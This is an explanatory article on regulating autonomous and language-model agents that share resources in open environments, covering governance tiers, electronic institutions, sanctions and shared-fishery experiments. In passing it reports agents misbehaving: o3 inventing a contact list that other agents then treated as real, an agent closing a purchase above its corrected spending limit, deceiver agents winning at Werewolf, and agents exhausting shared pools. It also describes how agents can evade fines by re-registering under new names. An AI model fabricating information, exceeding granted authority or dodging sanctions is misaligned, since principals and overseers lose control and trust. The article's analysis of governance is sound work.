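# Regulating and controlling autonomous agents that share common resources in open environments

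## Why openness, unfamiliar situations and shared resources make agents harder to control

An autonomous agent is software, or a machine run by software, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Examples include trading programs, self-driving cars, web crawlers and AI assistants that make purchases. An agent is easiest to control when a single organisation builds it, tests it for the conditions it will meet and can switch it off. It is harder to control when it works among agents that other people built, meets conditions nobody prepared it for, or uses something others also need, such as road space, server capacity or a reviewer's time. These difficulties often occur together, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

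### Basic terms

A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route through a flat is a simple autonomous agent. Autonomy is a matter of degree. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, measures it by how far an agent acts without stopping for human approval. Many recent agents are LLM agents, in which a large language model, a system trained on text, makes the decisions and the software around it supplies tools such as a web browser or a payment service. The model plans a step, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step.

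An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If a traveller asks a program to find a cheap flight, the principal is the traveller, not the firm that wrote the program.

In an open environment, no single party governs, agents from different owners can enter and leave, and nobody can inspect the inner workings of anyone else's agent. E-mail is an example, since no company runs the whole system, anyone can set up a mail server, and recipients cannot look inside the program that sent a message.

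An unfamiliar situation is unlike any that designers built, trained or tested the agent for. For example, a robot lawnmower faces one when it encounters a paddling pool that was not there last week.

A common-pool resource is hard to exclude users from, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Hot water in a shared house is an example, because nobody can easily keep a housemate out of the shower, and a long shower leaves less hot water for the next person.

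### Openness

Computer scientists have used "open" in several senses. *Extending Agents by Transmitting Protocols in Open Systems* (2014) applies the word to any system whose agents come from different organisations and may differ in design. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) emphasises that agents may enter and leave at any time, without necessarily telling the others. Nearly all the research it covered assumed a fixed set of agents that all start together, so much of the older theory does not apply to the Web.

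Openness also has degrees. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes them in terms of how much of a system somebody must rebuild when an agent joins or leaves. Some change is usually needed, since even a server that sends out personalised information has to add each new client to its lists. *PLATO* (2026) adds that tasks can also appear and disappear, and that an agent's own goals, preferences or capabilities can change while it runs. Changes within an agent are difficult for a controller because an agent that passed a check may later behave differently under the same name.

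Anyone trying to control agents in such a setting cannot inspect or reprogram most of them, and often cannot tell whose they are. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, assume that the Web's agents cannot be centrally controlled. Even an overview of the agents in use is hard to get. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agent systems, starts from the observation that it is unclear who develops the most influential agents and where they are used.

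Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as when a company's help-desk agent passes a ticket to its password-reset agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared space under an agreement, which the participants may write or a marketplace may impose. In open environments, no common authority exists. A federated system would already count as open under the 2014 definition above. The table summarises what Reid and colleagues write about the controls at each tier.

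| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of trust | Direct knowledge of each agent | A shared framework that binds the participants | Verified claims, or nothing |
| Tracing an outcome to an agent and its principal | One organisation can log every step | Logs stop at each organisation's border unless the participants agree to join them | Nobody has the standing to issue identities to all, and an agent can return under a new name |
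| Granting and withdrawing authority | The operator can revoke permissions and shut agents down | No organisation can undo a deal or a data transfer on its own | Nobody can enforce a shutdown across the whole environment |
| Oversight | Reviewers can reach all activity, though its volume may swamp them | Each organisation sees its own agents and misses patterns that span several | No platform sits between the participants to do the monitoring |
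| Testing | The operator can try out the whole system in a sandbox | Realistic tests need the other organisations' cooperation | Counterparties are unknown and may hide what they can do |

An operator that moves from singular to federated governance loses some of its power to reverse what its agents do. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 in its own systems while the agent is negotiating with a seller's agent. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A manager could cancel the order if the buyer and seller were departments of one firm, but the seller is a separate company, so the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. An agreement can partly make up for this lost power with cooling-off periods and a rule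 that both agents confirm the terms before committing.

In an open environment, agents also lose the agreement, and with it any assurance about who they are dealing with. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Any limit or vote that counts agents is weak under those conditions because one party can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. It also becomes hard to tell a clumsy counterparty from a hostile one. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which the agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even among competent people. This is indirect evidence about commerce, but it suggests that agents should not rely on their own impressions of strangers.

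An organisation can move down a tier without deciding to. For example, a firm may build a customer-service agent for human customers and find that some of them now send agents in their place. The system then includes agents that the firm does not control.

Reid and colleagues give an organisation two options besides staying out of open environments. The first is to restrict the agent to a few tools, a narrow goal, written procedures and fixed message formats. This suits repetitive work such as processing claims, but the agent can do little else. The second is to keep a general-purpose agent and join voluntary shared governance, which they call polycentric governance because many independent bodies each run part of it. The agent then has to connect to common infrastructure, such as an identity registry or a reputation system, find other agents that follow the same standards, and verify that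 they do.

The infrastructure for agents to join hardly exists yet. Technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organization issues the credentials. Participation is also voluntary, so the agents that most need watching are the least likely to sign up. Firms seem to have responded with caution. The consultations behind the report, a snapshot of mid-2026, found that companies mostly used tightly restricted agents to deal with outsiders, while consumers were adopting far freer personal agents.

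### Unfamiliar situations

A tightly restricted agent is easier to control partly because its designers can list what it might do. They set rules for what it must, may or must not do, and test its behaviour in cases someone anticipated. In other cases, the rules may be missing or wrong, and the test results are little help in predicting what the agent will do.

Kampik and colleagues argue that rules written in advance, however carefully, tend to lose relevance in an environment that never shuts down. Nobody can foresee every eventuality, and the mix of agents and the system's aims eventually change. Their scenario is a vaccination campaign in which agents act for patients and clinics. Eligibility may change at short notice, for example when a new variant appears. An agent can then be halfway through a plan that complied with the rules when it began but no longer does.

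How well an agent copes with an unfamiliar situation depends on how its designers built it to handle rules. Kampik and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. The first contains no representation of the rules, so an outside system has to enforce them, and that system blocks only the violations its designers imagined. The second can recognise a rule and decide whether to comply. The third can also help revise rules by reasoning about the values behind them. Agents that could help revise a bad rule would be more useful in a new situation, but they need more of the discretion that a controller is trying to limit.

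LLM agents can handle more unfamiliar situations than older programs because they take instructions in ordinary language and can change their plans as they go. The same flexibility can also lead an agent to do something its principal didn't intend. Reid and colleagues give an example in which two agents book the wrong flight without disobeying any instruction. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that doesn't specify a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

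A real case from mid-2025 lasted longer. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while helping to organise an event. Asked to look up the list, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours, while people told them repeatedly that there was nothing to find. Current models may not repeat the mistake, but the conditions behind it are not specific to one model. An instruction rested on a false assumption, and the agents had not been told what to do in that case.

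Better testing helps only up to a point. Reid and colleagues note that conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities before approval, and a general-purpose agent has no such list. Many projects therefore remain experiments or are narrowed to tasks that assessors can list. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation could instead approve each plan rather than the agent, or treat the agent like an apprentice and let it do more as evidence accumulates. Approving each plan brings back the human bottleneck that the agent was meant to remove. The comparison with an apprentice is loose, because an agent is not answerable for misconduct as an apprentice is.

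Other agents also create unfamiliar situations. A booking agent may pass its tests in a marketplace with a few rivals, then six months later compete with dozens for the same scarce slots. The tests no longer match the conditions it operates in, even though the agent has not changed.

### Shared resources

Competition for scarce slots would be a problem even if every agent were known, inspected and well tested. Suppose that n agents share a resource. An agent that takes one unit gains g, and the taking causes a total cost c, in delay or depletion, that falls equally on all n. The taker therefore bears only c/n. If its instructions mention nothing beyond its own principal's benefit, it should take the unit whenever

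g > c/n

The group as a whole loses whenever c is larger than g. Trouble lies in between, where c/n < g < c.

Suppose n = 10 agents share a resource, and taking one unit brings the taker a gain of g = 1 but causes a loss of c = 5, split equally among all ten. If one agent takes a unit, it gains 1 and loses 0.5, so it nets +0.5. The other nine lose 0.5 each, so the group as a whole ends at −4. If all ten take a unit, each gains 1 and loses 5, so each ends at −4. An agent that holds back while the other nine each take a unit ends at −4.5, because it gives up a gain of 1 to avoid a loss of 0.5.

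With the same g and c but only four agents, each agent's share of the cost of its own taking would be 1.25, and self-interest would be enough to stop it from taking. With six or more agents, self-interest favours taking. Free entry can therefore make a regulator necessary where none was needed before, even if no newcomer behaves worse than the founders.

The inequality also shows how large a charge or fine must be. In the ten-agent example, any charge above 0.5 per unit removes the incentive to take, and a charge of 4.5 makes the taker face the full cost of 5. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if the regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 5 per unit. In an open environment that chance may be very low, because the regulator must first find out whose agent committed the violation.

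Real commons are more complicated than this arithmetic, which assumes that costs split evenly and nobody meets twice. Users who meet repeatedly can retaliate or agree on limits, and the political economist Elinor Ostrom documented commons that lasted under monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions. Software agents do not automatically have such institutions, and language models have repeatedly exhausted simulated fisheries. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to a paid online service. Each agent calls the service whenever doing so advances its own task, so the allowance runs out well before it resets, and even the agents that used it modestly stall. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint would help across organisations, since a firm that programs its agents to hold back leaves more for competitors.

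Many digital and physical resources can take more users without any drawback until they are full. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) models this case. In every round, each of N agents decides independently whether to request one unit of a supply with capacity C, and the system overloads if total requests exceed C. The agents cannot communicate with one another. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), they also do not know that a limit exists or how many agents there are, which is roughly the position of a car charger on a busy street. Overload in that study fell to near zero when the resource was plentiful, so good behaviour when demand is low is poor evidence of how agents will behave when it is high.

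### Correlated behaviour

When capacity is fixed, the danger comes from the peaks in total demand, and those depend on whether the agents act independently. Let each agent's demand vary with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' demands: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the total is the sum of N individual variances and N(N−1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ². The standard deviation of total demand is therefore

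σ√(N(1 + (N−1)ρ))

For 100 independent agents, the standard deviation of the total is 10σ, because most of the individual fluctuations cancel. It rises to about 33σ when the correlation ρ between agents is 0.1, and to about 71σ when ρ is 0.5.

Suppose that each of the 100 agents requests one unit half the time, so that σ = 0.5 and average demand is 50. If the agents are independent, an operator who provides 65 units has a margin of three standard deviations, and overload is rare. If their requests are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the same margin is less than half a standard deviation. Average demand and each agent's request rate are the same in both cases, so neither these statistics nor an inspection of any single agent would reveal the difference.

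Agents can act alike without communicating. They may share a model, and even different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) explains that agents built from one model may also interpret a shared message in the same way, which links decisions that look separate. Forecasts of what others will do are especially tricky to share, because people and agents respond to them in ways that change the outcome. In the paper, the agents avoided the emptier road and people took it. The paper warns that total costs can fall in such a case while the remaining burden lands on one group.

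The formula does not depend on whether the agents are selfish. A hundred agents that are all willing to wait can still overload a server if they all wait for the same hour, and a price cut announced to everyone at once may cause a rush instead of spreading out demand. Making the agents more varied lowers ρ, but the phantom list still spread among the AI Village agents, which ran on models from different companies. Staggering the agents' requests lowers ρ more directly. If the agents take turns so exactly that one's request always replaces another's, ρ becomes slightly negative and total demand stays constant.

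### Instruments of control

Regulators and engineers have a fairly small stock of instruments for these problems.

- Regimentation makes a violation impossible, as when a server refuses every request above a set number. It stops only what somebody foresaw.
- Sanctions penalise a violation afterwards. They need detection, and a principal who can pay.
- Quotas fix how much one user may take in a period, and prices move the taker's cost from c/n towards c. A Sybil attack defeats a quota that counts agents instead of principals.
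- Circuit breakers pause or limit activity once a measured quantity passes a threshold. They can act before anyone knows why the agents moved together, but the threshold is hard to set.
- Identification ties an agent to a principal through a credential that others can check. It prevents little harm by itself, and most sanctions and quotas depend on it.
- Licensing makes permission to operate conditional on requirements that the applicant meets beforehand, and liability makes someone pay for harm afterwards. Both act on people and organisations, which have money and permissions to lose.

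## Electronic institutions: rules written as code for software agents

Multi-agent systems research is the branch of computer science that studies how autonomous agents cooperate and compete. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) points out that early researchers in the field mostly assumed agents would behave well. That assumption fails in an open environment. Esteva's research group chose to regulate the messages that pass between agents, not the agents' internal workings.

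The group called the result an electronic institution, a program that holds the rules for one kind of interaction, such as an auction, and applies them to every agent that takes part. Noriega (2006), in *Fencing the Open Fields*, compares it to a fenced plot in an open field. Agents inside the fence know the rules and can rely on the fact that everyone else there must follow them, whereas anything may happen outside.

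Electronic institutions also limit openness. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describes institutions that admit any agent, regardless of who wrote it or in what programming language, provided that it accepts a published set of conventions. This makes them closer to the federated deployments described above than to an environment with no common authority.

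### The parts of a norm

Researchers call the rules of such a system norms. A norm states what an agent must, may or must not do under given conditions. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write it as a condition, a duty or ban, a deadline and a sanction. A program also needs to know whom the norm addresses. For a server that many agents share, one norm might look like this:

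| Part | On the shared server |
|---|---|
| Addressee | Any agent running a bulk download |
| Condition | The server's load rises above 80% |
| Duty | Pause the download |
| Deadline | Ten seconds after the load passes 80% |
| Sanction | A fine of 20 credits |

An agent violates a duty if it has not acted by the deadline, whereas a ban ends at its deadline. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) adds a condition that has to stay true for the duty to remain in force. On the server, that condition would be a load above 80%. If the load falls back after four seconds, the duty lapses, and an agent that kept downloading has not broken the rule.

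Yan and colleagues also write sanctions as separate rules, so that a penalty can depend on the circumstances. In their example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If it misses the deadline, the program issues a fine, unless Alice is in an emergency. An uncollected fine would not deter Alice, so a second norm gives another agent, Bob, two seconds to collect it. If Bob fails to do so, it is removed from the system.

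Code must also define what the words in a norm refer to. If an agent slows its download almost to a stop, the program needs a way to decide whether that is a pause. Rules that settle such questions have the form "A counts as B in context C", which the philosopher John Searle made well known. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) builds a formal theory of regulation on this form. For example, a raised hand counts as a bid in an auction room but not in the street. If the definitions are loose, a self-interested agent can follow the wording of a norm without serving its purpose.

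### An auction house for software buyers

One of the group's longest-running examples is a fish market. In Mediterranean fishing towns, auction houses sell the catch by downward bidding. The price starts high and drops about four times a second until a buyer bids or it reaches the seller's minimum. The winner can take the whole lot or only some of the boxes, and the rest go back up for auction. Buyers had to be in the room, so a company buying in several ports had to send someone to each.

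MASFIT, a system for trading fish through software agents, was meant to remove that limitation. A supplier of auction equipment, the Catalan regional government and the fish markets of three ports backed it. The agents could bid in several markets at once, while the auctions in the room went on as before. The agents had to receive the same information as the people present and have the same chance to bid.

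Every participant in an electronic institution has a role. Only the institution's own agents can fill the staff roles, which cover tasks such as admitting buyers or running the auction. In MASFIT, outside agents join as buyers. Rights and duties depend on the role, so all buyers have the same ones even if their software is very different.

The designers divide the institution's business into scenes, each a conversation with its own rules. A buyer's agent in MASFIT first applies for admission to the federation of markets. It then enters a scene where it can look up past prices, and from there applies to a particular auction house. Once inside, it receives news of the lots on sale and gives instructions to a simpler program that places the bids.

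Within a scene, a state diagram specifies who may send which message and when. The table below shows a simplified auction round.

| State of the round | Permitted move | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The auctioneer opens a lot at a starting price | Price falling |
| Price falling | The auctioneer calls a lower price | Price falling |
| Price falling | An admitted buyer bids at the current price | Sold |
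| Price falling | The auctioneer closes the lot at the seller's minimum | Waiting |
| Sold | The winner states how many boxes it will take | Waiting |

Outside agents never contact each other or the auctioneer directly. Each sends and receives all its messages through a governor, a program that belongs to the institution. When an agent sends a message, the software checks whether the agent's role permits it in the scene's current state and whether the contents satisfy any further limits. In an auction with rising prices, for example, a bid must be higher than the last one. The software rejects any message that fails these checks, while a message that passes takes effect and may move the scene to its next state. A bid that arrives after the lot has sold therefore changes nothing, whether the cause was a slow connection, a bug or an attempt to cheat.

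AMELI, the software that runs these institutions, requires agents only to open a channel to their governor and send messages in the right form. An agent built on a language model could in principle take part on the same terms as any other.

A filter can block an agent's actions but cannot make it act, so it cannot collect payment from a buyer who wins a lot and then goes silent. One solution is for the institution to act on its own, as when an auction house charges the buyer and pays the seller without waiting for either. Otherwise, the software records the agent's obligation to send a particular message in a particular scene, and keeps the obligation on a list until the agent sends the message.

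Explicit rules also let designers find some mistakes before any agent joins. The group's design tool checks for scenes that nobody can reach, points where agents would get stuck, and obligations that no agent could fulfil. Another tool runs the market with simulated buyers and sellers, because a structurally correct set of rules can still produce a bad market. Once the institution is open, a monitoring program records every message, including rejected ones. Principals can use the record to see what their agents did, and the operator can use it to document fraud.

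Arcos and colleagues accept that an electronic institution disregards agreements and misconduct outside it. For example, two buyers who agreed by telephone not to bid against each other would break no rule that a governor could check.

There is little evidence of how well electronic institutions work in commercial use. When Noriega wrote about MASFIT in 2006, users were still testing it, and its commercial launch depended on the equipment supplier's business plans. His example of an institution in wide use is Compranet, the Mexican federal government's purchasing system, which opened gradually from 1996. It enforced deadlines, kept bids secret until the award and stored documents for appeals. But the law required federal bodies to use it, an advantage few designers can count on. Its users were also public offices and suppliers filing electronic documents, so Compranet is better evidence for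 coded procedures than for the control of autonomous agents.

### Blocking violations or punishing them

Dell'Anna and colleagues represent a system's possible behaviours as a set of branching paths. Regimentation removes some of these paths, for example by rejecting late bids. Sanctions leave all the paths open but penalise some of them, as a fine for late payment does.

Regimentation requires a checkpoint that every relevant act must pass through, but it does not always require identifying the agent. A server that caps total requests can reject any request over the cap without identifying the sender or relying on it to obey rules.

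Sanctions require more mechanisms. Yan and colleagues' model has five tasks: detecting an act that a norm covers, judging it and choosing a penalty, applying the penalty, checking whether behaviour improves, and revising the norms. A central authority can do this in a small system, but central control becomes impractical in a large, scattered one, so Yan and colleagues prefer to let agents supervise one another.

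Regimentation takes away more of an agent's autonomy than sanctions do, which matters most in emergencies. In the vaccination scenario of Kampik and colleagues, a physician's agent must follow a priority order and may not favour relatives. Suppose a thawed dose is about to expire and the only person still waiting is a relative. A system that made the forbidden injection impossible would waste the dose. If the rule is enforced by sanctions, the agent can go ahead and defend its decision afterwards.

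Designers could add an emergency exception to the hard limit, but they would have to foresee the emergency, and the program would have to recognise it when the request is made. A reviewer deciding on a sanction later has more evidence and more time, but the harm has already been done, so sanctions are a poor choice where a single violation would be disastrous. An emergency waiver like the one in Yan and colleagues' example also gives every agent a reason to claim an emergency, and someone has to check the claims.

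The two methods can work together. Kampik and colleagues suggest access policies for passive things, such as the freezer that holds the vaccines, and norms for the organisation whose agents use them. An unauthorised agent then cannot open the freezer, while an authorised one can still depart from the priority order and be held accountable for it.

### When a fine deters

With a gain g, a probability of detection p and a fine F, the expected penalty is pF, and the fine deters a self-interested agent if

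pF > g

If an agent gains 10 from a violation and the chance of detection is 5%, the fine must exceed 10/0.05 = 200 to deter it. Yan and colleagues mention work by Fagundes and others on agents that explicitly weigh the cost of a violation against the chance of detection.

Large fines cause trouble when the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose that it also fines innocent agents with probability q. An honest agent then expects to pay qF, and breaking the rule is unattractive only if

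(p − q)F > g

With p = 5% and q = 1%, the fine must exceed 250 instead of 200. At a fine of 250, an agent that never breaks the rule pays 2.50 on average each time the monitor checks it. If the monitor is as likely to fine agents that follow the rule as agents that break it, no fine deters violations.

An agent may also be able to leave and return under a new name. Let k be the cost of doing so, including any registration fee, forfeited deposit and lost reputation. An agent will pay the fine only if that is cheaper than starting again, so the most it can lose is the smaller of F and k. The condition becomes

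p × min(F, k) > g

If a new name costs 5, an agent that can gain 10 by cheating will profit even when detection is certain, because it can take a new name instead of paying the fine. Raising the fine from 200 to 2 million makes no difference. With a 5% chance of detection, the fine and the cost of a new name must both exceed 200 to deter cheating.

An operator can raise k by demanding a deposit of more than 200, although this shuts out principals with little money. It can also make newcomers earn their privileges. If an established name is worth 4 a day more than a new one, and newcomers need 60 days to become established, giving up a name costs 240, but honest newcomers bear that cost as well.

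Another route is identification, which a later section covers. In MASFIT, buyers had to sign a contract, provide guarantees and register with each auction house before their software could bid there. A cheating agent could hardly return under a new name unless its owner could also take a new name.

The deterrence condition also assumes that the agent compares the fine with what it gains by breaking the rule. An agent run by a language model may ignore a fine that its instructions don't mention, or obey a rule with no penalty simply because the rule is in its instructions.

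### Ostrom's principles as code

The rules described so far come from a designer, but Elinor Ostrom studied communities that made their own. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries that had lasted with others that had failed, and identified eight principles that characterised the lasting ones. The table lists each principle with a possible equivalent on a shared server.

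| Ostrom's principle | Possible rule on a shared server |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Only registered agents receive an access key, and the operator publishes the total capacity |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | Quotas rise at quiet hours, and principals who pay for more capacity get a larger share |
| A say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect | Principals vote on changes to the quotas |
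| Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users | Every principal can read the usage log |
| Graduated sanctions | A first violation brings a warning, a second a day at half quota, a third suspension |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | A principal can appeal to a person and get an answer within the hour |
| Freedom from outside authorities to organise | The hosting company leaves the users' agreed quotas in place |
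| Nested layers of organisation in larger systems | Departments divide the total between them, and each then divides its own share |

Programmers can express most of these principles with the parts already described, such as roles, an admission scene, a log and separate rules for sanctions. The seventh is different because it depends on how someone outside the system behaves.

Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis turned several of the principles into executable rules in the early 2010s. They used the Event Calculus, a logic that lets a program work out from past events what each agent may do now and what it owes. In their simulations of agents sharing a common pool, the principles helped institutions last and keep their members. As in any such simulation, the experimenters decide how often the agents cheat and how they react to punishment, and real principals may find ways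 of cheating that the experimenters never programmed.

Participation is probably the hardest principle to put into practice. Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, argue that online platforms have neglected it. Engineers have tried to adjust communities from above with incentives and experiments, and have paid little attention to who makes the rules. Frey and colleagues want designers to start with what they call the constitutional layer, the rules about how the other rules change and who takes part.

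They think that code makes user participation in rule-making more important. Code enforces rules more precisely and rigidly than human officials do, which gives platform owners a new kind of power over users. Few people can write it, so a small, fairly uniform group makes rules for a varied population whose needs it cannot easily predict. Letting users comment through a suggestion box or non-binding poll does not solve this, because it can make the rules seem more legitimate without giving users any more power.

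One reply is that dissatisfied users can move to a competitor, so designers have to consider their wishes. Frey and colleagues accept this where it is easy to found and change communities. Two of their three cases involved competing communities, and competition was more effective in one than in the other. Participation is even harder to arrange when the users are software agents, because votes would have to belong to the agents' principals to withstand Sybil attacks.

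*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses evolutionary theory to apply Ostrom's principles to firms that employ AI agents. Selfish strategies may win within a group, but groups whose members cooperate often do better than other groups. Rules such as graduated sanctions can favor cooperation by making selfishness less rewarding within the group. Harré divides the change in a firm's average performance into four parts: competition between groups, selection among the people within them, selection among the AI agents, and the interaction between people and agents.

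The division is useful because people and AI agents may face different pressures. A rule that restrains employees who fear for their jobs may not restrain an agent if the firm keeps whichever version earns the most. But Harré's argument is theoretical and leaves open how language-model agents would respond to coded sanctions in a working market.

### Changing the rules while the system runs

Even a well-designed norm can turn out to be wrong. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a €10,000 fine for breaking it. The operator wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. But a car that obeys the limit needs 40 minutes, so the operator can reach the goal only if drivers break the rule.

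A program could discover this from its records. If the system misses its goal when agents obey a norm, the norm is probably too strict. If it misses the goal when they violate the norm, a tougher version may help. Dell'Anna and colleagues classify revisions by how they change which paths count as violations. A relaxation makes fewer paths violations, a strengthening makes more, and any other change is an alteration.

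On the slow road, raising the limit to 20 km/h cuts the journey to 30 minutes. Lifting the limit halfway also works if cars then average at least 20 km/h. Applying the limit only in heavy traffic helps at quiet times but not when the road is busy. The operator could also cut the fine to €5, so that more cars would speed and arrive on time. But agents programmed always to obey would still need 40 minutes, so this option puts them at a disadvantage.

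These examples show how revision could work, but Dell'Anna and colleagues ran no experiments and assume that the monitors detect every violation. Real monitors may miss violations, so a norm could seem widely obeyed when it is not, and a program could then relax or strengthen it for the wrong reason.

In AMELI, the operator can install new rules by loading a new specification file, without further programming. Deciding who may change the rules is harder. Kampik and colleagues describe three arrangements: an outside body monitors agents' behaviour and revises the norms itself, agents propose revisions for an outside body to assess, or agents make proposals and the participants decide on them, perhaps by vote. Language-model agents in simulated fisheries have gone further and written their own rules, as the next section describes.

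An agent can ask for a rule change without drafting a norm, by telling the regulator that it would like to do something in a given situation without a penalty. Voting on the proposals demands more of an agent because it has to judge their consequences, and it may consider only its own benefit. Agents could also revise rules faster than a human overseer can evaluate them, and the rules might then swing back and forth.

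A change must also be lawful under the rules already in force. King treats this as another case of "counts as", in which a government's vote counts as enacting a new rule if existing rules give it that effect. The order of changes matters because each one can alter the conditions for the next. For example, redefining an institution's membership also changes who can vote on its next proposal. King's framework determines which changes are valid as the rules evolve. It can also check a set of rules against higher-level ones, such as a charter of rights, and identify the smallest corrections that would make the set comply.

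### What was missing in 2022

When Kampik and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, the theory of norms was well developed, but hardly anyone outside universities used it. Industry made little use of specialised languages for programming agents, and researchers' proposed standards for communication between agents had attracted little interest. Engineers who connected devices to the Web had practical standards with industry support, but these described norms mainly as advice to human developers, in a form that agents could not use.

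The Platform for Privacy Preferences, an earlier attempt at machine-readable rules, had failed. It was meant to let websites publish their privacy practices in a form that a user's software could read and act on. Its standards body declared it obsolete in 2018.

Kampik and colleagues list six research challenges. Two are turning norms into workable message protocols and running normative organisations across the Web. An agent that arrives at an unfamiliar organisation needs to find and understand its norms before deciding whether to join, and someone has to monitor compliance among agents and organisations that may exist only briefly. The other four challenges are enabling individual agents to reason about norms, governing norms that emerge from behaviour, handling conflicts and integrating the separate technologies.

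Conflicts are likely because one agent can belong to several organisations. In the vaccination scenario, a patient who moves between two states may need a second dose under rules that differ from those for the first. Researchers had methods for arguing about such inconsistencies, but had barely connected these methods to practical engineering.

The most popular architecture for agents that reason with explicit beliefs and goals also gave no guarantee of how long a decision would take. Developers could keep the rules simple and limit their overlap, but they could not promise that an agent would reach a decision within a ten-second deadline.

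## Experiments in which language-model agents share a fishery

The designer of an electronic institution sets its norms. Since 2024, researchers have also tested whether language-model agents can look after a shared resource when nobody gives them norms, mostly by having them fish in a simulated lake. Much of this work builds on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

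### How the lake works

Five agents, each running on a copy of the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every simulated month has the same steps:

1. Each agent decides privately how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out all five decisions at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish a ton at a time to randomly chosen agents until none are left.
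3. The program announces every agent's catch, and the agents discuss the situation in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything more. Otherwise, the run ends after 12 months. The agents' instructions explain these rules without encouraging greed or restraint.

A group of five agents can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely, because the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100. If each agent catches 12 tons a month, the stock runs out in the third month.

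| Month | Stock at the start | Catch | Left in the lake | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 (the agents wanted 60) | 0 | 0 |

If the group catches H tons every month and the lake is below its limit, a stock of S becomes

2(S − H)

The stock therefore holds steady at 2H, and any gap below that level doubles each month. A group that catches 51 tons a month needs a stock of 102, so it starts only 2 tons short, and after two months the lake still holds 94 tons. The gap then grows to 16, 32 and 64 tons, and the group empties the lake in the sixth month. An agent that waits for a visible decline before cutting back has little time left to act.

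Agents also have to give up more fish to restore the stock than they gained by overfishing. If each agent catches 12 tons for one month, each then has to drop to 6 tons to bring the stock back to 100, giving up 4 tons after gaining 2.

Even a selfish agent may have reason to hold back. If all five agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average, compared with 120 tons each if they all hold back for a year. If one agent takes 20 tons a month while the others stay at 10, the lake is empty in the third month, and the greedy agent ends up with 60 tons at most. But if the others cut their combined catch to 30 tons a month, the lake would last and the greedy agent would collect 240 tons in a year.

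### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river, running each model five times per scenario. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other ten models never did, and most of them usually exhausted the resource in the first month. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the variations the researchers tried are still useful because they give evidence about why the groups failed.

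One variation drew on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The experimenters added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average, and the groups harvested 29 more units. However, the sentence also gave the sustainable limit, so the number may have contributed as much to the gain as the moral idea did. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to study coordination, leaves the hint out because it supplies reasoning that the agents should produce themselves.

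The principle works very well when a designer can build it in. *Kant-Q* (2026) trains simple learning programs, with no language model, on the same fishery and has them learn a single action that applies to all of them. Each program catches 120 tons over the 12 months, exactly the 10 tons a month calculated above. But nobody can impose this method on agents from different owners.

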